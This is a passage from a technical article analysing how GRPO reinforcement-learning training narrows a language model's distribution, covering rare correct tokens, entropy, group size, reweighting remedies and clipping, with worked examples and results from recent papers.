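Under the ordinary gradient, the gap keeps growing. With very small average steps, $e^{-z_{\text{common}}}-e^{-z_{\text{rare}}}$ stays constant for two correct tokens with the same advantage, and so does the sum of all the logits. These two constants determine the whole path from the first context.

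| Chance of success | Common correct, ordinary gradient | Rare correct, ordinary gradient | Rare correct, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 87% | 0.784 | 0.084 | 0.124 |
| 98.4% | 0.947 | 0.036 | 0.141 |
| 99.85% | 0.987 | 0.012 | 0.143 |

The outcome is similar in the second context. The rare token's probability first rises to about 0.125, starts to fall when the common correct token's probability reaches about 0.57, and has dropped to 0.045 by the time the model succeeds 98.7% of the time.

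*ϕ-Update* (Li, Liu and Wei, 2025) studied a family of updates inspired partly by the natural policy gradient. It proved that the policy converges even when several policies are optimal, where earlier results needed an extra regularisation term. Convergence alone does not mean that every optimal token keeps its share, but in the single context above, the limit is 6/7 for the common correct token and 1/7 for the rare one.

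The natural gradient has a practical drawback. To remove the factor $\pi_v$ from a sample-based estimate, a trainer has to divide by it, so a token with a probability of 0.001 would receive a thousandfold weight whenever it was sampled. A single low-reward answer containing that token could then sharply lower its probability. GRPO uses ordinary gradients with respect to weights that all contexts share, usually with an optimiser that rescales those gradients, so a real model need not follow either path in the table exactly.

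### Rare tokens in failed answers

So far we have assumed that the rare token is as good as its common alternative. Rare tokens may also lose probability because they appear more often in failed rollouts, which gives them a lower average advantage.

Several measurements suggest that rare tokens are more common in wrong answers than in correct ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that before GRPO training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probability per token to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same questions at the end of 12 training runs, using GRPO and five related objectives. Average token entropy was higher in the wrong answers in all 12 runs, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out equality in 10.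 Higher entropy suggests rarer tokens, because *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5 models tended to sample lower-probability tokens at positions where they were more uncertain.

But appearing in failed answers does not by itself lower a token's probability on average. Suppose a model makes an early mistake, then writes hesitantly, with many rare tokens, until it reaches a wrong answer. If nothing it wrote after the mistake could have changed the outcome, $A_v$ equals $\bar A$ at each later point and the penalties cancel on average. They also cancel when contexts share parameters, because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero in every context.

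A rare token loses probability for this reason only if choosing it leads to success less often than choosing the alternatives. Suppose a common token has a probability of 0.9 and leads to success 80% of the time, and a rare one has a probability of 0.1 and leads to success 50% of the time. The rare token's advantage is −0.27, and its log-probability falls by $0.049\eta$ on average. This is consistent with the objective, since moving probability to the common token raises the expected reward. It can still lower pass@k if the rare token leads to a method that works on problems where the common token's method fails.

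Such penalties could also spread through shared parameters to rare tokens that work. The correlation between low probability and failure doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Covariance and the loss of entropy

The most widely discussed account of narrowing under GRPO starts from the same average update. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain falling entropy by a covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. The account has two steps. For any small change in the logits, the change in entropy is approximately

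$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi_v,\ \Delta z_v\big)$$

so entropy falls if the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones. Substituting the average policy gradient update then gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi_v,\ \pi_v(A_v-\bar A)\big)$$

Cui and colleagues write $A_v$ where this formula has $A_v-\bar A$. The two agree if the advantage averages to zero in each context. *CE-GPPO* (2025) states this assumption in its derivation. GRPO subtracts the mean reward for the whole prompt, so the assumption generally fails partway through an answer, because the chance of success has by then risen or fallen.

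In the worked example, entropy falls by $0.057\eta$ on average in the first context and rises by $0.081\eta$ in the second. The rare correct token's probability moves in the same direction as entropy in each context. For the natural policy gradient, the second quantity in the covariance is $A_v$, and entropy in the first context also falls, by $0.092\eta$. Both correct tokens gain probability under this update, so the fall in entropy comes entirely from the wrong token's loss. A drop in entropy is therefore weak evidence that a model is losing correct alternatives.

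Cui and colleagues tested the account by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, taking one step per batch. The covariance and the rate of entropy loss followed similar curves, starting large and then settling at a lower level. The covariance stayed positive throughout, which is consistent with entropy never recovering. It was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the model's likely answers usually being right on easy prompts, so that probability and advantage rise together. The worked example suppresses the rare correct token under the same condition.

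For this test, Cui and colleagues treated each complete answer as a single action and used its average log-probability per token. The similar curves therefore support the account more strongly for whole answers than for individual tokens. The researchers also found that a small minority of tokens had very high covariance. On the first training step, covariance averaged 1.4 for the top 2% of tokens and 5.7 for the top 0.02%.

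Later tests have given mixed results. Yu, Li and Wu computed the covariance over the full vocabulary between successive checkpoints of 11 training runs. The covariance correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases and accounted for 94% of the variation in its size. But they used the actual logit changes, so the result confirms only the first step, which follows from calculus whenever the changes are small. It does not test the second step's assumption about how advantages cause those changes.

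Jin and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the covariance and the change in entropy. They suggest the theory may fail here because it assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, which moves each parameter in direct proportion to its gradient. Only the second step uses that assumption, so the two results are compatible. Entropy falls when the logits of likely tokens rise relative to the others, but the simple formula may predict poorly how much a real optimiser raises them.

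### Entropy change for each sampled token

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, break the average down into individual draws. If the model samples a token with probability $p$ in a rollout with advantage $A$, a small step changes the entropy at that position at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\eta}=-A\,\Phi(p),\qquad \Phi(p)=p(\log p+H)-\sum_v\pi_v^2(\log\pi_v+H)$$

YSS and colleagues derive the same expression in other notation. $\Phi$ is positive for tokens whose probability is above a threshold and negative for those below it. This threshold is always greater than $e^{-H}$. In the first context, the threshold is about 0.50, so both the wrong token, with a probability of 0.3, and the rare correct token count as high-surprisal.

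The signs of $A$ and $\Phi$ give four cases:

- Rewarding a low-surprisal token lowers entropy.
- Rewarding a high-surprisal token raises it.
- Penalising a low-surprisal token raises it.
- Penalising a high-surprisal token lowers it.

(The corollary in *STARE* prints $A<0$ for the case of a rewarded high-surprisal token. This is a misprint for $A>0$, as the wording and the theorem make clear.)

In the first context, the figures are as follows, with the entropy change in units of $\eta$.

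| Token sampled | Probability | Advantage | $\Phi$ | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.135 | −0.040 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.190 | −0.133 |
| Rare correct | 0.1 | +0.3 | −0.238 | +0.071 |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives the average of −0.057 again.

Luo and colleagues also prove that $\Phi$ averages to zero under the model's own distribution. The common token contributes 0.6 × 0.135 = 0.081 to this average, and the other two together contribute −0.081. So if advantages were unrelated to the tokens, entropy, like the logits, would not change on average.

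This result limits one of their explanations for collapse. They argue that in successful answers, low-surprisal tokens greatly outnumber high-surprisal ones, so the updates that lower entropy outweigh those that raise it. But rarer tokens have larger effects per draw, and because the average is zero, these larger effects exactly offset their lower frequency. Entropy falls only if likely tokens also tend to earn higher advantages, the correlation Cui and colleagues describe.

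In a long answer, most tokens have little influence on the final result, so this correlation should be weak at most positions. Luo and colleagues infer that a slight extra weight on rewarded high-surprisal tokens should stop the decline in entropy. In their experiments, a weight of 1.01 slowed the decline and 1.05 made entropy grow. In the first context, however, the choice of token determines whether the answer is right, and the rewarded rare token would need a weight of about 9 to keep entropy constant.

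Penalties cause most of the entropy loss in the table because the wrong token is unlikely. In the second context, the wrong token is the most likely, and penalising it raises entropy. Most sampled tokens had a high probability, so both penalties and rewards often fall on likely tokens. That fits what Jin and colleagues conclude from theory and experiments, that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse.

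### Dividing by the standard deviation

The averages so far leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Within one context, this division scales every logit change by the same factor, so the model follows the same path as in the earlier table, but faster. The division affects rare tokens by changing how much each prompt contributes to training.

For a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, the ordinary policy gradient follows $\nabla p$, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. In a large group, the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO follows

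$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla p$$

The weight in front is 2 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and about 10 at either 1% or 99%. Extra weight on hard prompts is often welcome, but the formula gives the same extra weight to prompts that the model almost always solves. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing by the mean reward instead, which makes the weight approach $1/p$ as group size grows. That weight also favours hard prompts but falls to about 1 on easy ones.

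A common correct token is most likely to dominate on easy prompts. Suppose a context has a common correct token at 0.9, a rare correct token at 0.05 and a wrong one at 0.05. Without the division, the rare correct token loses $0.036\eta$ on average, twice as much as in the first context. With the division, it loses $0.164\eta$, about four times as much as in the first context with the division.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that this extra weight adds to distribution sharpening if a dataset contains many overly easy prompts, but leaves a detailed test to future work. The effect is probably modest, because small groups weaken it. Most small groups on a very easy prompt contain no wrong answer, so they give no signal. With eight rollouts, the average weight is 1.9 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and only 2.6 for one at 99%.

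The paper's experiments also include RLOO, a related method that subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the standard deviation. When a 360-million-parameter model was trained on GSM8K for up to 50 epochs, pass@k fell heavily under both GRPO and RLOO, and both methods pushed the success rates of individual prompts towards 0 or 1. Because RLOO also produced this sharpening, dividing by the standard deviation cannot be necessary for it.

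*ANCORA* (2026) reports that early runs with the two kinds of division showed no large or consistent difference in final performance. Those runs were not a controlled comparison, and a loss of diversity may not show up in final performance.

### Fewer samples, fewer chances to recover

As a token's probability falls, it is sampled less often and has fewer chances to regain probability. If eight rollouts all pass through a point, the chance that at least one of them picks a given token there is about 57% if the token's probability is 0.1, but 8% if it is 0.01. The factor $\pi_v$ in the average update accounts for this. At the same advantage, a token at 0.01 receives a tenth of the average update that it would receive at 0.1.

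Luo and colleagues describe a feedback loop of this kind for entropy. As the distribution concentrates, the model samples fewer high-surprisal tokens, so rewards for those tokens do less to spread it out again. Stopping the decline in entropy therefore takes a larger weight the later the correction begins.

Yao and colleagues argue that the loop can reverse. In their account, training first raises the probability of good tokens that the model already samples often, while the best token may stay rare. The most likely token's probability then rises more slowly as it approaches 1. If the model still occasionally samples the best token, that token has a positive advantage and the most likely token a slightly negative one, so probability starts to shift back to the best token.

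The recovery can be very slow. Suppose the favourite succeeds 80% of the time and a better token always succeeds but has a probability of 0.02. The better token's log-probability rises by $0.008\eta$ per average update, compared with $0.264\eta$ for the common correct token in the second context. If the better token's probability has fallen to 0.002, the rise is ten times smaller.

A rare token can recover this way only if it earns a higher reward than the most probable token. In the worked example, the rare correct token earns the same reward as the common one, and its advantage shrinks towards zero as the wrong token disappears. Once every rollout in a group is correct, the reward does nothing to restore the rare token's probability.

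## Simulations of small groups: correct answers that were never sampled

The averages so far cover every token the model might sample. A real GRPO update uses only the 8 or 32 rollouts of one group, and a rare correct answer is often missing from them.

In the first worked context (common correct token 0.6, wrong token 0.3, rare correct token 0.1), an update changes the rare token's log-probability by $-0.018\eta$ on average. If the baseline is the true success rate, the standard deviation is about $0.047\eta$ with 8 rollouts and $0.023\eta$ with 32, so even in the larger group, the random variation is typically larger than the average change.

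For a single choice like this one, group size changes the length of the average update but not its direction. The group's mean reward includes the rollout being scored, which multiplies the average update by $1-1/G$, a reduction of one eighth when $G=8$. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the update again but keeps the tokens' average changes in the same proportions. Small groups therefore make each step noisier without adding an extra average push against rare answers. Because each update changes what the model samples next, the feedback loop described in the previous section can amplify a lead that an answer gained by chance.

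### The chance of missing a rare answer

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group changes the model without containing a given kind of rare correct answer. Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability $\mu$, and the correct answers that use one unusual method have a total probability of $\tau$. A group of $G$ rollouts misses that method with probability $(1-\tau)^G$. Some of those groups give no reward signal, because every rollout is correct (probability $(\mu-\tau)^G$) or every rollout is wrong (probability $(1-\mu)^G$). Subtracting both cases leaves

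$$P(\text{signal, but no rare answer})=(1-\tau)^G-(\mu-\tau)^G-(1-\mu)^G$$

For a prompt with a 50% success rate and a method with a probability of 2%, the formula gives these figures:

| Rollouts in the group | Group gives a signal | Group contains the rare method | Signal, but no rare method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
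| 128 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

With two rollouts, half the groups are unanimous and produce no update. With eight, nearly every group produces an update, but only 15% include the rare method. An update that misses the rare method is most likely at six rollouts here, and this peak moves to larger groups as the method gets rarer. Bay and Yearick likewise treat group size as a budget that depends on how hard the prompt is.

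The formula gives the 84% miss rate, but not how much the method loses in each miss or gains in the other 15% of groups. The average update from the previous section weights these losses and gains together and can be positive or negative, so the miss rate alone does not show that the method declines.

### What happens to an answer outside the group

To find the cost of a miss, treat each complete answer as one option in a single softmax. Adding up the updates from draws $a_1,\dots,a_G$ and dividing by $G$, the logit of option $v$ changes by

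$$\Delta z_v=\frac{\eta}{G}\Big(\sum_{j:\,a_j=v}\hat A_j-\pi_v\sum_j\hat A_j\Big)$$

GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so the second term vanishes. The logit of an option that nobody drew therefore does not move, as at the first token of equally long answers, and its probability changes only through the softmax normalisation. For rewards of 1 and 0, the change in the log-probability of an unsampled option $u$ works out as

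$$\Delta\log\pi_u=-\eta\,\sigma\,(m_{\text{correct}}-m_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the two $m$ terms are the average probabilities of its correct and its wrong rollouts. Every unsampled option changes by the same proportion, whether it is right or wrong.

In the first context, the common correct token has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong token 0.3. If a group contains five draws of the common correct token and three of the wrong one, the rare correct token loses $0.145\eta$. If the two probabilities are swapped and the group contains three correct draws and five wrong ones, the rare token gains $0.145\eta$. A correct answer that is missing from a group therefore loses probability when the model already gives the sampled correct answers more probability than the wrong ones.

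Plyusov and colleagues describe a second way for unsampled correct answers to lose probability, which does not occur in GRPO. Their formula uses raw rewards, so each unsampled logit changes by $-\eta S\pi_u/G$, where $S$ is the sum of the probabilities of the distinct options drawn, each multiplied by its reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, $S$ is positive whenever the group contains a correct answer. The update then lowers unsampled logits directly, in addition to the probability those options lose through normalisation. GRPO subtracts the group mean from the rewards, which removes this direct effect. The miss probability in the table is the same in both cases because it depends only on the draws.

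*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) finds that the logit of an unsampled answer doesn't change under GRPO. It concludes that the answer's probability must fall, but this is true only when $m_{\text{correct}}$ exceeds $m_{\text{wrong}}$.

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, arrive at the same comparison by solving for the policy that would be optimal if the sampled group were the only evidence and a KL penalty kept the model near its starting point. That policy divides the probability of every unsampled answer by the same factor. If the least likely correct answer in the group is more probable than the most likely wrong one, the factor always exceeds 1, so every unsampled answer becomes less likely.

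They also prove that with unlimited samples, the optimum of this objective never lowers the probability of any correct answer, and they attribute the loss of correct answers to finite groups. But the proof covers only the end point of training with a KL penalty, and many recipes omit that penalty. Small groups can cause the loss, but ordinary gradient steps can also lower the probability of a rare correct answer during training even without sampling noise, as they do in the first context.

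### A simulation with 128,000 actions

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argued for much larger groups. Its theory splits the change in the total probability of correct answers into a part from sampled options, which is never negative, and a part from unsampled options, which can be negative. The size of the second part depends on the sum of the squared probabilities of the unsampled options. An option with probability $p$ contributes $p^2(1-p)^G$ to this sum on average, so its contribution shrinks as the group size $G$ grows.

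The simulations used a softmax policy over 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The correct actions started with a total probability of 0.63; one had a probability of about 0.0005 and the rest about 0.00006 each. Over 1,000 steps, with group sizes from 4 to 51,200, larger groups raised the total probability of correct actions faster. Small groups often left some correct actions less likely than they were at the start, but with very large groups no correct action lost probability.

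This last result depends on the correct actions starting with almost equal probabilities. By the condition in the previous section, a correct action here loses probability on average only if its probability is below about 0.00004, and all the correct actions start above that. But in the first worked context, the rare correct token would lose probability even with an infinitely large group.

Plyusov and colleagues reran the simulation to see which correct actions kept their probability. They measured retained mass, the share of the initial correct probability that has not been lost:

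$$M=1-\frac{\sum_{v\ \text{correct}}\max(0,\ \pi_0(v)-\pi_t(v))}{\sum_{v\ \text{correct}}\pi_0(v)}$$

The retained mass $M$ is 1 if no correct action has fallen below its starting probability and close to 0 if a few actions hold almost all the probability. Total correct probability rose at every group size from 2 to 131,072. $M$ stayed fairly high in the smallest groups, collapsed at intermediate sizes and recovered in very large ones. It stayed near 1 throughout only at the largest size, where a group's chance of missing any particular correct action is below one in a thousand at the start.

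Every run lasted 1,000 steps, so runs with the smallest groups drew only 2,000 samples in total. These runs kept more of the initial distribution partly because they learned less. Plyusov and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times that of the original simulation, but the same pattern appeared at the original rate over 50,000 steps. They caution that the group sizes at which concentration occurs depend on the starting distribution and do not carry over to language models.

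The simulated update also differs from GRPO's in a way that should speed up concentration. It centres the rewards but multiplies each sample's contribution by the probability of the sampled action, where GRPO uses the importance ratio, which is 1 on a fresh batch. The weighted contributions no longer sum to zero, so the logits of unsampled actions drift. The average direct push on an action also grows with the square of its probability, so an action twice as likely as another gets four times the push instead of twice.

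### Collapse from an even start

Lochab and colleagues ran a much smaller simulation, with 20 tokens of which three are correct. They tried three starting ratios for the correct tokens and ran each five times for 300 steps. With ratios of 4:2:1 and 1.5:1.2:1, the correct token that started with the highest probability also finished with the highest in every run. The total probability of the correct tokens stayed high, but by the end the entropy among them was 16% of its maximum with the first ratio and 32% with the second.

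When all three tokens started with equal probability, every run still collapsed to one of them. The first token won three times and the others once each. The average update initially favours none of the three, so over many runs each would win about a third of the time. In any single run, though, one token is drawn more often by chance, and from then on the average update widens its lead. The reward does not prevent this, because a model that always gives one correct answer scores the same as one that spreads its probability over all three.

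Fan and colleagues saw the same effect in a classifier with a few labels. They trained it for 500 steps on a single input representing a Persian cat and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian". It always settled on one label, and which one depended on chance early in training. Larger groups delayed the collapse without preventing it. Dividing by the standard deviation also slowed the collapse, while momentum and the AdamW optimiser, which most language-model training uses, typically made it worse. *BroRL* reports a greater benefit from large groups, but its simulation has thousands of nearly equal correct actions and a fixed number of steps.

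### Group size in a language model

Plyusov and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B at five group sizes on about 39,000 mathematics problems. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks. Its last column shows how much training raised the surprisal per token of correct answers that were rare under the original model.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Rise in surprisal of rare correct answers |
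|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.9 | 70.5 | 0 |
| GRPO, 2 rollouts | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| GRPO, 4 rollouts | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| GRPO, 32 rollouts | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

Single-attempt accuracy improves steadily with group size, but pass@256 falls to its lowest point at eight rollouts and then partly recovers. The miss formula suggests this dip and partial recovery, and the last column follows the same pattern. For that column, Plyusov and colleagues sampled 800 answers to each of 256 training prompts from the original model and kept the 1% of correct answers with the lowest probability per token. A rise of 0.68 means that the typical token in those answers became about half as likely.

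An answer can be rare because its method is unusual or because its wording is odd, and the surprisal figure does not distinguish the two. Plyusov and colleagues also chose each run's checkpoint by its pass@1, so the checkpoints may come from different stages of training. They describe the match between their results and their theory as qualitative.

*BroRL* also reports an experiment on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt. Switching to 512 rollouts improved its mathematics further, while more training with 16 made it worse. Larger groups also left fewer prompts without a reward signal, so the gains may not have come from preserving rare answers.

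### Giving easy prompts less weight

The remedy in *F-GRPO* multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1-\hat\mu)^\gamma$, where $\hat\mu$ is the share of correct rollouts and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. A group with seven correct answers out of eight keeps 35% of its weight, and a group with one correct answer keeps 94%. With $\gamma=0.5$, the factor changes GRPO's large-group weight on a prompt with success rate $p$ from $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ to $1/\sqrt p$, which removes the extra weight on very easy prompts. Because the factor is the same for every rollout in a group, it shrinks the advantage of a rare correct answer in an easy group as much as that of a common one.

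With eight rollouts on Qwen2.5-7B, the reweighting raised average pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 for GRPO, from 69.3 to 72.5 for DAPO and from 73.2 to 76.8 for CISPO. It also raised GRPO's pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6. Pass@256 improved in all nine combinations of three models and three training methods. Plyusov and colleagues also measured the combined probability of the five least likely correct answers to each of 97 prompts. On 89 of the prompts, this probability was higher after the reweighted training than after plain GRPO.

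Much of the gain over GRPO may come from making smaller updates. The new factor reduces the average size of the advantages, so Plyusov and colleagues also ran plain GRPO with a learning rate lowered to match. That run reached a pass@256 of 69.2, a gain of 5.1 points, compared with 6.2 for the new factor. GRPO with a KL penalty reached 72.0, with a pass@1 of 37.2. A bonus for unlikely correct answers, designed to counter what its inventors call rank bias, reached 69.1. Differential smoothing, which adjusts the rewards of correct and incorrect answers separately, had the highest pass@256 in this comparison of GRPO variants, at 73.8.

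### Giving rare correct answers more weight

Lochab and colleagues instead shift reward between the correct answers within a group. Their objective penalises departures from an even spread of probability over all correct answers. In practice, they redistribute a fifth of the correct rollouts' total advantage in inverse proportion to each answer's probability, leaving the total unchanged. If a group has four correct rollouts with a probability of 0.6 and one with a probability of 0.1, the rare one's advantage rises by 40% and the advantage of each common one falls by 10%.

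In the 20-token simulation, this kept the probabilities of the three correct tokens close to equal without making wrong tokens more likely. An ordinary entropy bonus also kept probability spread across the correct tokens, but only by giving some to wrong tokens as well. The next table gives average pass@1 / pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks and includes a version of the weighting from *F-GRPO* for comparison.

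| Model | GRPO | Less weight on easy prompts | More weight on rare correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 39.1 / 77.4 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 46.7 / 81.2 | 47.6 / 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 31.8 / 71.6 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

Both changes raise pass@64 on all three models. Reducing the weight of easy prompts lowers pass@1 each time, whereas Plyusov and colleagues found no such drop in their own averages. The largest single gain for the method of Lochab and colleagues is 13 points, or four problems out of 30, for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME. They also measured the share of equations in a correct answer that do not appear in the other correct answers to the same problem. It averaged 0.215 with their method, 0.182 with GRPO and 0.154 with an entropy bonus, so the extra pass@64 does seem to come with more varied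 solutions. Because they made one update per batch, clipping did not contribute to these differences.

Inverse-probability weights are harder to use on long answers than on three tokens. The probability of a whole answer is a product over hundreds or thousands of tokens, so two correct answers can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, and the least likely one can receive nearly all of the redistributed advantage. Fan and colleagues considered dividing each advantage by the answer's probability but found that this made training highly unstable. Lochab and colleagues limit the problem by redistributing only a fifth of the advantage.

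Fan and colleagues settled on multiplying the advantage of each correct answer by the number of wrong answers in its group. This raised average pass@8 by 1.9 to 2.4 points over GRPO on three Qwen3 models, and average accuracy by 1.4 to 1.6 points. But pass@8 gives little information about answers with a probability well below a few percent. The multiplication also stops the advantages from summing to zero. In a group of eight with one correct answer, they sum to about +16, so the update directly lowers the logits of unsampled answers, as in the raw-reward formula. The other two remedies avoid this because one scales all the advantages in a group equally and the other preserves the total advantage of the correct answers.

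### From separate options to written answers

In the simulations with separate actions, the policy samples from the same options hundreds of times, and each option has its own logit. Language-model training rarely returns to a prompt that often. Plyusov and colleagues trained for up to ten passes through the data, so each prompt produced at most ten groups and 80 rollouts. A method with a 2% chance of appearing in each rollout would be absent from all 80 about a fifth of the time. Lochab and colleagues made only two passes, with 16 rollouts per prompt. A lead that builds over hundreds of updates cannot develop on one prompt in so few passes. If the same loop narrows language models, it must operate mostly across prompts, through shared parameters, which simulations with separate logits do not model.

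Long written answers also almost never repeat word for word, so nearly every specific correct answer is missing from any group of practical size. The miss formula is informative only for sets of similar answers, and its result depends on how one divides the answers into methods. An answer outside the group may still gain probability because it shares steps with a rewarded one. The exact cancellation of unsampled logits also fails once the rollouts diverge.

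Plyusov and colleagues provide evidence that the shared parameters matter. They trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters to solve mazes in which only one sequence of moves counted as correct, so training could not suppress rarer correct alternatives. Even so, pass@k on unseen mazes often dropped early in GRPO training before recovering. With eight rollouts, GRPO finished at a pass@1 of 72.2% and a pass@256 of 73.4%, so the model solved most mazes either nearly always or almost never. Reducing the weight of easy prompts raised these figures to 83.4% and 84.0%, so this remedy helps even when there are no alternative answers to preserve.

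Fan and colleagues tried to model how training on one prompt affects related prompts, which they call semantic coupling. They trained their classifier only on a Persian cat and measured its accuracy on a Siamese cat. Accuracy fell faster when the two inputs were more alike and when the groups were larger, so larger groups can do more damage on other inputs. However, training lowered the probability of "Siamese" because it is a wrong label for a Persian cat. The experiment therefore shows interference between similar inputs, but it does not show that a preference for one correct answer over another spreads between them.

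A language model with very few possible actions comes closer to the simulations. In *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose which of four genetic analysis tools to run, which gives 16 combinations. The reward favoured answering correctly with few tools. They could calculate exactly how often all six samples in a group would receive the same reward, which was 0.2% of the time for a policy that chose at random and 20.8% after GRPO training. When they instead trained on combinations drawn evenly from all 16, accuracy rose with the number of combinations considered in each update, and just two per update beat GRPO by 4 points. That comparison also changed the reward and added an entropy bonus, but drawing evenly does continue to include combinations that the model has stopped choosing.

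## Evidence on clipping: which rare tokens are allowed to rise

The derivations so far cover the first step on a batch, when the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. On later steps, clipping could add to the narrowing if rare tokens reach the limit sooner than common ones. Clipping cannot be the only cause, since Cui and colleagues took one step per batch and still saw entropy fall.

### Equal ratios, unequal room

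With an upper limit of 1.2, a rewarded token that had a probability of 0.01 when the model sampled it can rise only to 0.012 before its reward stops counting. A token that starts above about 0.83 never reaches the limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1. A token at 0.9, for example, would need a probability of 1.08. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule that, under an active upper limit, a token's probability can rise by at most $\varepsilon$ times its starting value.

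The next table shows how far a token's logit must move to reach each limit if all the other logits stay fixed.

| Starting probability | Upper limit (ratio 1.2) | Logit rise needed | Lower limit (ratio 0.8) | Logit fall needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.79 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | none | – | 0.72 | 1.25 |

A token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper clipping limit after a tenth of the logit rise that a token at 0.8 needs. It also gets there in fewer steps, because each draw of a rare token moves its logit by nearly the full $\eta A$. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that, for a small step, these effects together make the standard deviation of the ratio proportional to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's starting probability. In measured ratios, the variance follows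 $1-\pi$ to the power 1.90 ± 0.14, close to the predicted 2. Ratios should therefore spread about ten times as widely at a probability of 0.01 as at 0.9, but only slightly more widely at 0.001 than at 0.1. This means the effect of clipping differs much more between likely and unlikely tokens than between rare and very rare ones.

The limit resets with every batch, so clipping slows the rise of a rare token's probability but doesn't cap it. If the ratio stopped at exactly 1.2 in every batch, the probability would take 26 batches to rise from 0.001 to 0.1.

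Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that clipping should not be based on the ratio. Clipping blocks a token's rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 because the ratio is 100, even though the probability changes by less than 0.01. It allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a change of 0.19, because the ratio is 0.808. They prefer to measure total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the tokens' probabilities. This equals half the average of $|\rho-1|$ over tokens drawn from the old model, so clipping in effect uses a single sample to estimate how much the whole distribution has changed. Qi and colleagues prove that total variation, summed over an answer, limits how far the true change in reward can fall short of what the unclipped objective predicts.

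### Which tokens reach the limits

Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and listed the 50 tokens clipped most often at step 50. In rewarded answers, where the upper limit was 1.28, the list includes digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Let", "Wait", "Since" and "Instead". In penalised answers, where the lower limit was 0.8, it includes "However", "Thus" and "Wait", along with many digits and symbols. Qi and colleagues conclude that clipping interferes with tokens that matter for reasoning. However, they ranked the tokens by raw count, which favours common words, and "the" comes first in one list and second in the other. The lists show that clipping affects ordinary words, but they don't show that it affects reasoning words disproportionately.

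The probabilities of the clipped tokens are more direct evidence. In a run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most clipped tokens had a probability below 0.15 when the model sampled them, often where entropy was high. *DLER* (Liu, Dong et al., 2025) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-R1-7B, trained to reason more briefly. Clipping removed about 1% of tokens, and these had much lower probabilities than the rest. "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" were among the tokens that hit the upper limit most often.

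Some rare tokens may reach a clipping limit even when the policy has not changed. Training systems usually generate rollouts with one program and compute gradients with another, and small differences in arithmetic give the same token slightly different probabilities in each. Qi and colleagues compared the two programs on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with identical parameters and found that the ratio of the two probabilities was highly volatile for rare tokens, while total variation stayed stable. For example, if the probabilities differ by up to 0.0003, a token at 0.001 can get a ratio of 1.3, but a token at 0.9 gets at most about 1.0003.

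This problem arises when the trainer divides by the probability from the sampling program. Many systems avoid it by recomputing the old probability with the training program, which makes the ratio 1 at the first step. Qi and colleagues advise against recomputing, because training collapsed in their tests when the limit used recomputed probabilities.

### Raising the upper limit, and what the lower one does

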